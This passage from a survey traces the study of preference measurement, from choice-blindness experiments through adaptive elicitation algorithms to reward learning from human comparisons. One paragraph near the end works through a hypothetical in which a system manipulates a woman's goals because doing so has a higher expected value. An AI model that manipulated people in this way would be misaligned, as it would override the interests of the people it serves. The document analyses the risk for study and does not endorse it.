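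This result is partly reassuring for pairwise choices, because the order of the wines did not change and a ranking requires only the order. It is much less reassuring for anyone who wants to know how much the keyboard is worth to its buyer, or whether she would rather have the keyboard or the money.

### Faces, jam and tea

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people would notice if they were given the option they had not chosen. Their 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in three of 15 rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other face. Participants caught no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they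 had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the wrong face had.

Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports a similar result with food. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and sampled it again after the experimenters had secretly switched the contents. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

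A participant who doesn't report a swap may still have had a preference. It may have been slight and soon forgotten, or the participant may have been reluctant to accuse the experimenter. But the results weaken one common check on an inferred ranking, which is to show it to the chooser and ask whether it looks right.

### Preferences built in the answering

Paul Slovic drew a general conclusion from such experiments, most fully in a 1995 article on the construction of preference. He held that people often have to work out a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question makes easy to use, whereas the usual view is that they already have one and the question measures it more or less accurately. Asking for a price draws attention to dollars, asking for a choice draws attention to reasons for picking one option over another, and adding a decoy to a list draws attention to the easiest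 comparison.

Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated the strongest form of the view with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls balls and strikes as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. If the third umpire's view holds for preferences, better questions can't bring a researcher closer to a person's true ranking of two bets, because there isn't one. The student who valued the long shot more but chose the safe bet would have formed one preference when valuing the bets and another when choosing between them, without being mistaken about either. A researcher would need some reason beyond the student's answers to call one of them the real preference.

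Careful repetition would not settle the matter either. He gave the same choice three times, and the anchored students gave orderly prices. Someone who builds an answer by the same method each time will be consistent, so this theory also predicts a good fit to one ranking as long as the method of asking stays the same. A researcher can tell the two views apart only by changing the method of asking.

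The view that people construct their preferences when asked does not hold for all preferences. Hardly anyone picked the decoys, whatever else was on the list, and people do not need to construct a preference for $20 over $10. The experimenters mostly tested close choices and trade-offs between unlike things, where a small influence can change the answer. But researchers also most want to measure preferences in close choices, since they have little reason to test obvious ones.

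### Several rankings in one person

Part of the case for hidden rankings is that Tversky and others used a flawed test for cycles. They treated one option as preferred to another if someone chose it more than half the time. But a person who switches between transitive rankings can produce a cycle in these majorities, just as a group can when its members have different transitive rankings.

Suppose an office worker buys soup (A), curry (B) or a sandwich (C) for lunch. He ranks them ABC on cold days, BCA on days when he is very hungry and CAB on days when he is in a hurry. The three kinds of day are equally common, and the canteen offers only two of the three dishes at a time.

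| Kind of day | Soup or curry | Curry or sandwich | Sandwich or soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (ABC) | Soup | Curry | Soup |
| Hungry (BCA) | Curry | Curry | Sandwich |
| Hurried (CAB) | Soup | Sandwich | Sandwich |

He chooses the dish named first in each column two thirds of the time, so his majority choices form a cycle even though his preferences have never been intransitive.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made this their main argument against Tversky. They reexamined his data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that most of the apparent cycles were compatible with a mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues later fitted mixtures of the same general kind to language models.

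Tversky's first participant shows how much the choice of test matters. If choices come from a mixture of rankings, the three rates in a cycle can't add up to more than 200%. This participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, which adds up to 215%. But with 20 answers per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 17 points, so the excess could easily be chance. Two of the other participants reach 235% on their worst trio of gambles, more than two standard errors over the limit. Chance is a less likely explanation for either result alone, but with eight people and ten trios each, we should expect a few large excesses.

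Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who had himself retested Tversky's gambles, replied that averages throw away the evidence that matters. The statistical test used by Regenwetter and colleagues treats every answer as independent of the others, as if the office worker drew a new ranking for each question. Moods tend to last longer than that. Imagine three people who each answer all three lunch questions once a day:

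- The first keeps one of the three rankings all day. His answers on any one day never form a cycle.
- The second draws a new ranking for every question. Her answers form a cycle on a third of days, since the chances of the two possible cycles are 8/27 and 1/27.
- The third has no rankings at all. On two days out of three he prefers soup to curry, curry to the sandwich and the sandwich to soup, and on the remaining day he reverses all three. He forms a cycle every day.

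All three people have the same two-thirds rates over a year, so a test that uses only the rates can't tell a chooser with stable moods from one who is never transitive. To tell them apart, Birnbaum asked each question more than once within a session and studied whole patterns of answers. If someone repeats the same cycle in both halves of a session, slips and changes of mood don't explain it well. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) used this approach and found few people who repeated Tversky's pattern. Birnbaum's results on transitivity therefore mostly agree with those of his opponents, although he rejected their method.

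Some cycles do seem to be real. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, lottery B pays $1, $6 or $8, and lottery C pays $3, $5 or $7, with each prize equally likely. All three have the same average payout, but A pays more than B five times in nine, and the same odds favour B over C and C over A. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, without any noise or change of mood. Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of answers, even after they allowed for noisy but transitive choosers.

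People may also vary their answers on purpose. Unlike Tversky, who had hidden his repetitions, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) told participants that they would face the same question three times in a row. Even so, 71% of them gave different answers at least once, mainly on hard questions, where neither bet was clearly better. Many said afterwards that they had changed their answers deliberately, and some paid a small fee to let a coin decide.

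These people can't have forgotten their last answer, and their tastes are unlikely to have changed within a few seconds. Some may have wanted to spread their bets, although only one answer would count for payment and a mixture of two bets can't beat the better one in expected utility. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a rate of 67% would normally mean a modest difference in score plus random error. Here it can mean that someone decided to pick one bet twice and the other once, in which case the answers are not independent and the variation between them is part of what the person wants.

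### Noise that looks like a change of mind

If people construct preferences by choosing, a choice should change what they want afterwards. Psychologists had believed since the 1950s that it does. In a standard experiment, a participant rates some household goods, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. Her rating of the chosen item usually rises and her rating of the rejected one falls. The common explanation was that people talk themselves into liking what they chose.

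Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) pointed out that fixed preferences and noisy ratings would produce the same result. Suppose a toaster is worth 6 to a participant and a lamp 4, and each rating is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. A quarter of the time, she will rate both at 5. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose between them. She takes the toaster because she likes it more, and when she rates the two again, her ratings average 6 and 4. The two-point gap reflects a preference she already had, which the errors in her first ratings had hidden.

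Chen and Risen checked this by having some participants rate the items twice before choosing. The gap also appeared between these two ratings, where the choice can't have caused it. The old experiments therefore could not measure how much choosing changes preferences, but later researchers who removed the artefact still found an effect.

Choice blindness offers a way round this problem. In a later study by Johansson and colleagues, some people were given the face they had rejected and didn't notice the swap. When they chose between the same two faces again, they picked the rejected face much more often than people who had been given the face they chose. Their first choice had gone against that face, so it can't have revealed a hidden liking for it. Apparently, believing they had chosen it was enough to make them more likely to pick it.

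## 2000–2025: algorithms that choose the next question

People tire of answering questions, so computer scientists and marketing researchers have written programs that try to learn as much as possible from each answer by using the answers so far to pick the next question. Nearly all of these programs assume the person has one target in mind from start to finish. The experiments on bets and decoys give some reason to doubt this assumption, though less when someone is looking for a particular picture than when she is choosing between gambles.

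### PicHunter

Most of these programs run the same loop. The program keeps a probability for every possible target, asks a question and revises the probabilities after the answer. It stops when one target is likely enough or when another question would gain too little. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

new probability of target i ∝ old probability of i × chance that someone who wants i would give this answer

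Suppose there are eight equally likely pictures, and the program asks whether the target is among the first four. People answer wrongly 10% of the time. If the answer is yes, the probability of each of the first four rises from 12.5% to 22.5%, and the probability of each of the others falls to 2.5%. Because no probability falls to zero, a single wrong answer can't rule out the target.

PicHunter, built at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, was an early program of this kind for finding pictures. *Target Testing and the PicHunter Bayesian Multimedia Retrieval System* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 1996) describes a version that showed four pictures at a time from a collection of 4,522 photographs. The user, who never typed a description, clicked on any that resembled her target, or on none, and asked for four more until the target appeared.

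To apply Bayes' rule, the program needed the chance that someone looking for a given picture would click on each picture displayed. Cox and colleagues estimated this from 18 simple measurements of each picture, such as its brightness and the share of its area that was green. The more often a displayed picture was closer to the target than the other pictures displayed on these measurements, the higher its estimated chance of a click. They also assumed that each click depended only on the target and the current display. They admitted that this might well be false, since earlier pictures probably affect a person's frame of mind, but expected the effect to be small.

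One of the program's designers found all 20 of his targets, after an average of 53 displays. A systems programmer who had not worked on it found 19 of 24, and his successful searches averaged 57 displays. Searching the collection at random would take about 565 displays. Eight secretaries found the target in only six of 11 searches. One was looking for a flamingo and chose pictures with curves like the bird's neck, but none of the 18 measurements captured curvature. Her target was fixed and her answers were sensible, so the problem was the model used to interpret them.

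This version always displayed the four most probable pictures, and the user's choice among them often revealed little. If a user looking for an eagle in flight clicked on an aircraft against the sky, the program would show her aircraft after aircraft. The displays looked relevant, but her choice among four similar aircraft did little to show whether she wanted an aircraft or an eagle. In *The Bayesian image retrieval system, PicHunter*, Cox, Miller and colleagues (2000) set out the fuller theory, including a rule that picks the display whose answer is expected to remove the most uncertainty. Papathomas, Cox and colleagues tested this scheme on people in *Psychophysical experiments on the PicHunter image retrieval system*, and their results agreed with the earlier simulations.

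### How much information an answer carries

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the probability of target i. With 1,024 equally likely items, H is 10 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits the items evenly removes one bit if the answer is always right, so ten questions are enough. *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features* (2019) notes that choosing such even splits is known to be nearly optimal when there are no errors.

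If 10% of answers are wrong, an even split removes less. The person's mistakes have an entropy of their own:

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits

If 10% of yes-or-no answers are wrong at random, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits of information about the target. Identifying one item among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so finding it with near certainty requires at least 10/0.53, or about 19, questions on average, however the program chooses them. If 25% of answers are wrong, it requires at least about 53.

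These figures also depend on mistakes being independent. If the flamingo searcher always looks for curves, asking the same question again will produce the same mistake.

*Bayesian Multiple Target Localization* credits an early search method, probabilistic bisection, to Horstein in 1963. The method finds a target on a line by repeatedly asking which side of a point it is on, choosing each point so that the target is equally likely to be on either side. To search pictures or films, a program needs some map of which items resemble which. *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features* also covers the case where no map is supplied and the program has to learn one from people's comparisons. On two real datasets, the program needed about as many questions when it had to learn the map as when the map was supplied. People also tried the method to look for film actors, and *Fast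 Interactive Search with a Scale-Free Comparison Oracle* (Chumbalov, Klein and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar study with portraits.

### What an answer is worth

Someone looking for a film to watch doesn't need the program to learn everything about her taste. She needs a good film. The expected value of information measures a question by how much it should improve the final recommendation:

EVOI = expected value of the best recommendation after the answer − value of the best recommendation now

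Suppose a film service has three films left to offer and two equally common types of viewer, who value the films as follows.

| Viewer | Horror film | Musical | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fan | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Musical fan | 0 | 10 | 6 |

If the service asks nothing, it should recommend the comedy, which is worth 6 to everyone, because the other two films are worth 5 on average. If it asks which type the viewer is and always gets the right answer, it can recommend a film worth 10, so the question is worth 4. If 10% of answers are wrong, the film it recommends is worth 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. That averages 9, so the question is worth 3.

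If 40% of answers are wrong, following the answer gives 6 on average, the same as the comedy. The question is then worth nothing, even though the answer still carries about 0.03 bits. If the viewer would never watch either of two films, a perfectly accurate answer about which she dislikes more could carry a whole bit and also be worth nothing.

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, objected to information gain because often little of the information affects the recommendation. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, faced a related problem when choosing which people to survey in order to rank items for a whole group. A standard rule picks the person whose answers should add the most information about all the unknowns in the model. In their experiments on artificial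 data, this rule appeared to work poorly for finding the group's ranking. They proposed dividing the estimated gap between each pair of items by its uncertainty, and choosing the person whose answers should most raise the lowest ratio.

But the expected value of information can also mislead a program that looks only one question ahead. If 40% of answers are wrong, one question about the viewer's type is worth nothing, so the program would never ask it, even though two independent questions are worth 0.48 together. The two answers agree 52% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 69% of the time, which makes the matching film worth 6.9. If they disagree, the service can still recommend the comedy.

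### Minimax regret and polyhedral methods

Both of these rules need probabilities, which a new service may not have. Minimax regret needs only a list or range of possible utilities. The regret of a recommendation is how much less the person values it than the best item for her. The program finds the largest regret each item could cause and recommends the item for which this is smallest. The horror film and the musical could each cause a regret of 10, while the comedy could cause at most 4. Questions are useful if they reduce this worst-case regret, and the program can stop asking once it is small enough.

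The rule avoids recommendations that would be badly wrong for any type of viewer, but it doesn't depend on how common each type is. Even if 99% of viewers were horror fans, it would recommend the comedy to a new viewer, although the horror film would be worth 9.9 on average.

Market researchers keep track of a range of possible utilities in much the same way. In conjoint analysis, they describe products by their attributes and use people's choices to estimate each attribute's weight. Suppose a laptop buyer gives battery life a weight w and screen quality a weight 1 − w. If she prefers a laptop whose battery is five points better to one whose screen is five points better, w must be above 0.5. If she then prefers three extra points of screen quality to one of battery life, w must be below 0.75. With more attributes, the weights still possible form a many-sided solid, or polyhedron, and each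 choice cuts away part of it along a plane.

The marketing researchers Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and Duncan Simester used this geometry to choose the questions. Their program takes the centre of the polyhedron as its current estimate of the buyer's weights. It then finds the polyhedron's longest axis, which is the direction in which least is known, and makes up products for which the buyer's choice should cut the polyhedron across that axis into pieces of similar size. The polyhedron then shrinks quickly in that direction.

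A strict version of this method cannot recover from a wrong answer. Suppose the buyer's true weight for battery life is 0.3, but she answers the first question carelessly and picks the laptop with the better battery. The program then rules out every weight below 0.5, so even if she answers every later question correctly, the estimate will settle just above 0.5. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to use probabilities instead, because a biased answer then makes the true weights less likely without ruling them out.

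### How few comparisons are enough

Sorting fifty unrelated options can take 215 pairwise questions, but in 2011 Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak showed that far fewer are needed if the options have a simple structure. They assumed that each option is a known point in a space of d dimensions, and that the person ranks options by how close they are to her ideal point.

The result is easy to see in one dimension. Suppose fifty wines differ only in sweetness, and a taster prefers wines closer to her ideal sweetness. She prefers the sweeter of two wines exactly when her ideal lies above the midpoint between them. The midpoints of the 1,225 pairs divide the scale into at most 1,226 intervals. All ideals within an interval produce the same ranking, so at most 1,226 of the 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible rankings can occur. An algorithm that halves the remaining rankings with each question finds hers in at most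 11 questions.

If the wines also differ in acidity, each pair has a dividing line instead of a midpoint. The 1,225 lines cut the plane into fewer than 751,000 regions, so twenty questions would be enough to single out one region if each question halved the number remaining. For n options that differ in d attributes, the number of possible rankings grows roughly as n^(2d). Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm goes through the pairs one by one and skips any whose answer follows from earlier answers. On average it needs slightly more than d log n questions.

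The program needs fewer questions only if it chooses each one using the answers so far. The taster's ideal lies in one small region, and the program has to ask about the pairs whose lines form that region's edges. If it picks pairs at random, it will have to ask about almost all of them before it has covered the ones it needs.

The saving in questions also depends on whether the map includes every feature that matters to the taster. If the taster cares about grape variety too, and the map shows only sweetness, the program will infer some answers wrongly. It will seldom detect these errors, because it skips the questions that would reveal them. Jamieson and Nowak also devised a version for answers that are only probably correct, but it does not make up for a feature missing from the map.

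### Recommending a set and asking about it

A service can show a viewer several films at once to recommend something she will like, or to ask which she prefers and learn from her choice. Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier showed in 2010 that, if people always pick their favourite from the set, the best set to recommend is also a best set to ask about.

As a recommendation, a slate is worth whatever each viewer's favourite in it is worth to her, averaged over the possible viewers. As a question, it is worth the average value of the single film that the service recommends after seeing her choice. The proof has two steps:

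1. A slate is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation, because the service can always recommend the film the viewer picked.
2. Take any slate and replace each film by the one the service would recommend to viewers who pick it. The new slate is worth at least as much as a recommendation as the old one was as a question, because each viewer can take the film the service would have given her or a better one.

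Together these show that replacing the films never makes a slate a worse question. If the film service asks viewers to choose between the horror film and the comedy, musical fans will pick the comedy. The service then knows their type and recommends the musical, so the slate is worth 10 as a question. It is worth only 8 as a recommendation, since musical fans would get only the comedy. Replacing the comedy with the musical gives a slate worth 10 either way.

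Programmers can therefore start with almost any slate and keep replacing its films until it stops changing. The method usually finds a good question quickly, though not always the best one. If viewers make mistakes, a replacement can make the question worse, but only up to a limit that Vendrov and colleagues restate from Viappiani and Boutilier.

### Large catalogues and longer plans

Even this shortcut is slow for a large catalogue, because each replacement requires scoring every item. Checking every possible question is impractical. Vendrov and colleagues report that an exhaustive search over the 1.4 million pairs in a collection of 1,682 films took more than a day. A catalogue of a million books has about 500 billion pairs.

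They let the program make up items. It treats each item on the slate as a point that can move freely among the real ones, and moves the points in whatever direction most increases the expected value of information. When the points stop moving, it uses Viappiani and Boutilier's replacement step to exchange them for real books. To choose a slate of five from a million books, one version took about 3 seconds and a simpler one took 1 second. A conventional method that built the slate one book at a time took nearly 18 seconds.

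The new method did not always choose better questions. In simulated searches of the film collection, it took six pairwise questions to cut regret to about a tenth of its starting level. A much simpler method, which drew two plausible users at random and showed the favourite film of each, took five. With slates of five films instead of two, the best methods needed three or four questions. On the book collection, the new method at first did worse than its rivals, and it caught up only when it started from slates chosen by the simple method.

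Exhaustive search also fell behind after doing best on the first two questions about films, probably because it chose the best single question each time and so missed pairs of questions that are useful only together. Planning ahead would help, but with fifty options, five rounds of pairwise questions and answers can unfold in about 9 × 10¹⁶ ways.

Wang and colleagues address this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Their program simulates sequences of questions and answers, running more simulations of the sequences that have reduced uncertainty most so far. It uses the results to choose the next question, then plans again after the real answer. They report that in computational studies on real and artificial datasets, this method reduced uncertainty more than rules based only on the immediate gain.

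They call their problem "preference construction", but use the term differently from Slovic. They assume that the participant already has a preference model that generates all her answers, and they construct an estimate of it. Vendrov and colleagues likewise tested their methods on simulated users, whose utilities stayed fixed and whose mistakes followed the same logistic curve that was built into the program. Such tests can show that one rule needs fewer questions than another, but not how well either would work with a person who behaves differently.

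### When the person changes her mind

In 1996, Cox and colleagues tested PicHunter on searches for one known picture because such a search has a right answer. They contrasted this with open-ended browsing, where the goal can change. An interior decorator, for example, might start with one scheme in mind and end up with another after seeing what the database contains.

Suppose the decorator is choosing from 1,024 sofas, one for each combination of ten yes-or-no properties such as leather or fabric, high back or low. She never makes a mistake, and the program asks about each property once. After five questions she changes her mind and wants the sofa that is the opposite on all ten properties. The program combines the first five properties of the old sofa with the last five of the new one. Exactly one sofa fits, and the program gives it a probability of 100%, although she never wanted it. None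 of her answers contradicts another, so the program can't detect the error from them.

A program that allows for mistakes can recover from a change of mind, but slowly. Suppose that every question separates her old choice, A, from her new one, B, and that the program assumes 10% of answers are wrong. Each answer then multiplies the odds by nine towards A or B. If nine of the first ten answers favour A, the odds are 9⁸, or about 43 million to one, in its favour. If she then changes her mind and gives five answers in a row for B, the odds are still 729 to one in favour of A. Allowing for the occasional slip, she would need about ten answers after the change to bring the odds back to even. A program that stops at 99% certainty would have recommended A long before that.

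The 1996 version of PicHunter set the probability of every displayed picture to zero, on the reasonable assumption that the user would have stopped if her target had been among them. Later answers changed a picture's probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stayed at zero. If the user decided that she wanted a picture she had passed over earlier, the program could not bring it back.

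For browsing, Cox and colleagues suggested gradual forgetting, in which recent answers count for more than old ones. One way to do this is to assume a small chance, before each answer, that the target has changed. If the decorator's program allows a 5% chance of a switch between A and B, A's probability can never rise above about 99.3%, however many answers favour it. From there, two answers in a row for B raise B's probability to 84%. But a decorator who still wants A will produce the same result by slipping twice in a row, which happens in one pair of successive answers in a hundred if the error rate is 10%. The program therefore has to balance reacting quickly to real changes against ignoring slips. The right balance depends on how often people change their minds, which someone has to find out separately.

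A person's answers can also shift while the target stays the same. In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) had ten people play a version of Twenty Questions. Each player chose a secret word and told the program whether other words were relevant to it. One version of the program modeled the player's answers as coming from a fixed set of relevance scores. Another modeled the player as trying to predict its next question and possibly answering to steer it. Over 20 target words, players did noticeably better with the second version, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. A player might call a loosely related word relevant because she expected that answer to lead to better guesses. A program that ignored this could treat her tactics as errors or as a change of target.

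The obvious check is to repeat some early questions later, as Birnbaum did when he tested for cycles. If the decorator's program repeated its first five questions at the end, all five answers would be different, which would reveal the change, but the search would be 50% longer. A program that assumes a fixed target and error-free answers will never repeat a question, because it calculates that the answer would add no information.

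## 2009–2024: training systems on comparisons

The decorator's program asked all its questions before it recommended a sofa, but a search engine has to learn while people are using it, so its users get poor results whenever it tries a poor ranking. From 2009, some computer scientists worked on systems that learn from comparisons during use, and others used comparisons to train robots and chatbots.

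### Dueling bandits

A gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, has to divide her money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In 2009, Yue and Joachims adapted this problem for search engines in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. In their version, the learner picks two options each round and finds out only which one won, not how much either paid. A search engine can compare two ranking formulas this way by mixing their results in one list and checking which formula's results get more clicks. *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* recommends the approach for anything that people can compare easily but that has no natural scale of reward, such as the taste of food.

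The learner tries to keep its total regret low. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give the usual definition, which depends on how far the best option beats each of the two on show. If A is best,

regret of showing X and Y = ½ [(P(A over X) − ½) + (P(A over Y) − ½)]

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time. The penalty is 0.15 for showing B and C, 0.05 for showing A and B, and zero for showing A against itself. Most algorithms in the survey therefore look for the best option as quickly as they can and then show only that option.

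An engine that has settled on A will not detect a change in its users' tastes. The standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that win rates never change. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) drops that assumption and finds that the lowest regret a learner can guarantee over T rounds then grows like T^(2/3) with comparisons, but only like √T with numerical rewards. For a million rounds, that is 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) also lets win rates change, but one of its two settings still requires a single option that no other option beats in any round.

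It isn't always clear which option is best. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) compares two definitions of the best option. A Condorcet winner beats every other option head to head. There isn't one here, or in MSLR-WEB10k, a real dataset for search ranking. A Borda winner has the highest average win rate. Here it is A, with 60%, compared with 50% for C and 40% for B.

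A Borda winner always exists, and a learner can find it by matching each option against random rivals. But users who had to choose between A and C would mostly take C. Other researchers count how many rivals each option beats, which leaves all three tied in this example. Others look for a lottery over the options that no single option beats. Here that lottery shows C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, even though A has the best average. The choice rates don't determine which definition to use. Yue and Joachims, in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, dealt with a milder irregularity, in which A beats both B and C, and B beats C, but A beats C by a smaller margin than it beats B.

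### Rewards for robots

A robot arm can move in endlessly many ways, so roboticists cannot list every movement as they could list a search engine's ranking formulas. Instead, they use comparisons to estimate a reward function, a formula that scores any movement, and the robot then looks for movements with high scores. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* because few people can demonstrate exactly how an arm with many joints should move, or say how many points a driving manoeuvre deserves.

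Their program keeps a range of possible reward functions and generates pairs of movements whose comparison should rule out as much of that range as possible, much as Toubia's program did for laptop buyers. In a driving task, it found the desired reward function faster than methods that chose their questions differently or didn't generate new movements.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, still considered comparisons very inefficient on their own, because each answer carries so little information about a complicated function, so they combined comparisons with demonstrations. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) also combines the two, and explicitly assumes that the reward function is stationary, meaning that the person's goal does not change. Biyik and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning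 of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, save computing time by choosing questions in batches.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train neural networks. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and either picked the better one, called them equal or skipped the pair. A reward network learned to predict the person's choices while a second network learned to act in ways that earned high predicted rewards. The next clips came from the second network's latest attempts.

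With each clip's total predicted reward as its score, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance P that the person picks clip 1. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the chance to

Q = 0.9P + 0.05

Training adjusts the reward network to make the following loss as small as possible over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln Q + μ₂ ln(1 − Q)]

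If the person picked clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If she picked clip 2, the values are reversed, and both are ½ for a tie.

The allowance for random answers reduces the effect of mistaken clicks. Suppose the network scores clip 1 ten points above clip 2, and the person clicks on clip 2 by mistake. Without the allowance, that click would add 10 to the loss, and training would change the network a good deal to reduce it. With the allowance, the click adds only 3, because Q can never exceed 95%.

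The team chose questions by training several reward networks on different samples of the answers, then asking about the pairs on which the networks' predictions disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation to the value of information, and on some tasks it did worse than asking about random pairs.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary training with the true reward. On seven Atari games, training with 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for an Atari game. However, the results with human comparisons come from single runs, and team members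 judged the backflips themselves.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the team collected them only at the start, the clips covered too little of the game, and the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Spreading the questions over hours of training solves this problem, but it relies on the judges keeping the same standard throughout. Christiano and colleagues suspected that inconsistency between contractors was one reason human answers sometimes taught the system less than simulated ones.

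Developers now use comparisons in post-training, the stage at which they refine a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, covers the two-step method, which uses a separate reward model; direct optimization, which does not; and methods in which an AI model supplies the feedback. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a direct method for systems that act in a series of steps. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with an option's strength defined as the probability that the system would produce it, raised to an adjustable power. With a power of 1, if the system is twice as likely to produce X as Y, the formula predicts that people will prefer X two times in three. If people prefer X more often than that, training makes the system even more likely to produce X.

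### Opposite goals behind the same choice

The fitted rewards depend on the 10% error rate, which was an assumption. If people pick one clip over another 90% of the time, the plain Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 2.2 between them. Assuming that a tenth of the answers are random raises the gap to 2.8 for the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't identify the right kind of error to assume.

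They illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, which with the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Alice could fold, but she calls, so they compare hands. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confident betting means he has them. Both accounts explain her call, though they give her exactly opposite goals.

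Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people can often tell what Alice wants by watching her in other situations, but people who do this already assume that she chooses sensibly. For example, if she folds a winning hand when she knows what Bob is holding, most people would conclude that she wants him to win. Someone who assumed that she always picks what is worst for her would conclude the opposite.

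Another reply is to look inside the chooser. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour, and whether it called when its chance of winning was high or low. This works only if the program's variables represent what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain don't come with names that tell us what they represent.

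Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Writing these down would take a long time. To correct for the social security numbers that shifted the students' prices, for instance, one would need to know how large the effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The problem need not stop engineers when they can check the result in some other way, such as by watching a robot do a backflip. It is more serious when the inferred goal is the only evidence of what someone wants.

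The same uncertainty can give a system a reason to manipulate people. Suppose a system can serve a woman's present goals and achieve a value of 10. It could instead change her so that she wants something very easy to provide, which would be worth 100 by her new goals and 9.5 by her old ones. If the system assigns even a 1% probability to the new goals being what she really wants, manipulating her has an expected value of about 10.4, which is higher than the 10 from serving her present goals.

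### Pooled choices and average win rates

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one set of scores to them all. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied what those scores mean when the answers depend on something missing from the data, such as who is answering, what day it is or how the person understood the instructions. They call this missing information hidden context.

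If people compare random pairs of options, a Bradley–Terry fit provably ranks the options by average win rate. In the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and an option with a higher score always has a higher predicted average. Developers who use this method therefore select the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate, whether or not they meant to use that rule.

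Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, with a utility of −1, while for the other 20% its utility is 20. An answer that includes the information has an average utility of 3.2, but it wins only 20% of comparisons with an answer that leaves it out and has a utility of 0 for everyone. Training on these comparisons would therefore make the chatbot mention the grants less.

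Majorities outvoting minorities is only part of the problem. In another of their examples, three groups of people value options A, B and C as follows.

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But the fitted model ranks B first because B beats C so often. If developers left C out, the model would rank A first, so the order of A and B depends on whether the options include C, which only a tenth of people like best.

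In this case developers could notice the problem by checking the model's fit. The model predicts that B will beat A about 54% of the time, but B actually wins 40% of the time. In other cases the comparisons can't reveal the problem. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, and B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If B were instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1. People would choose B half the time in both cases, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two.

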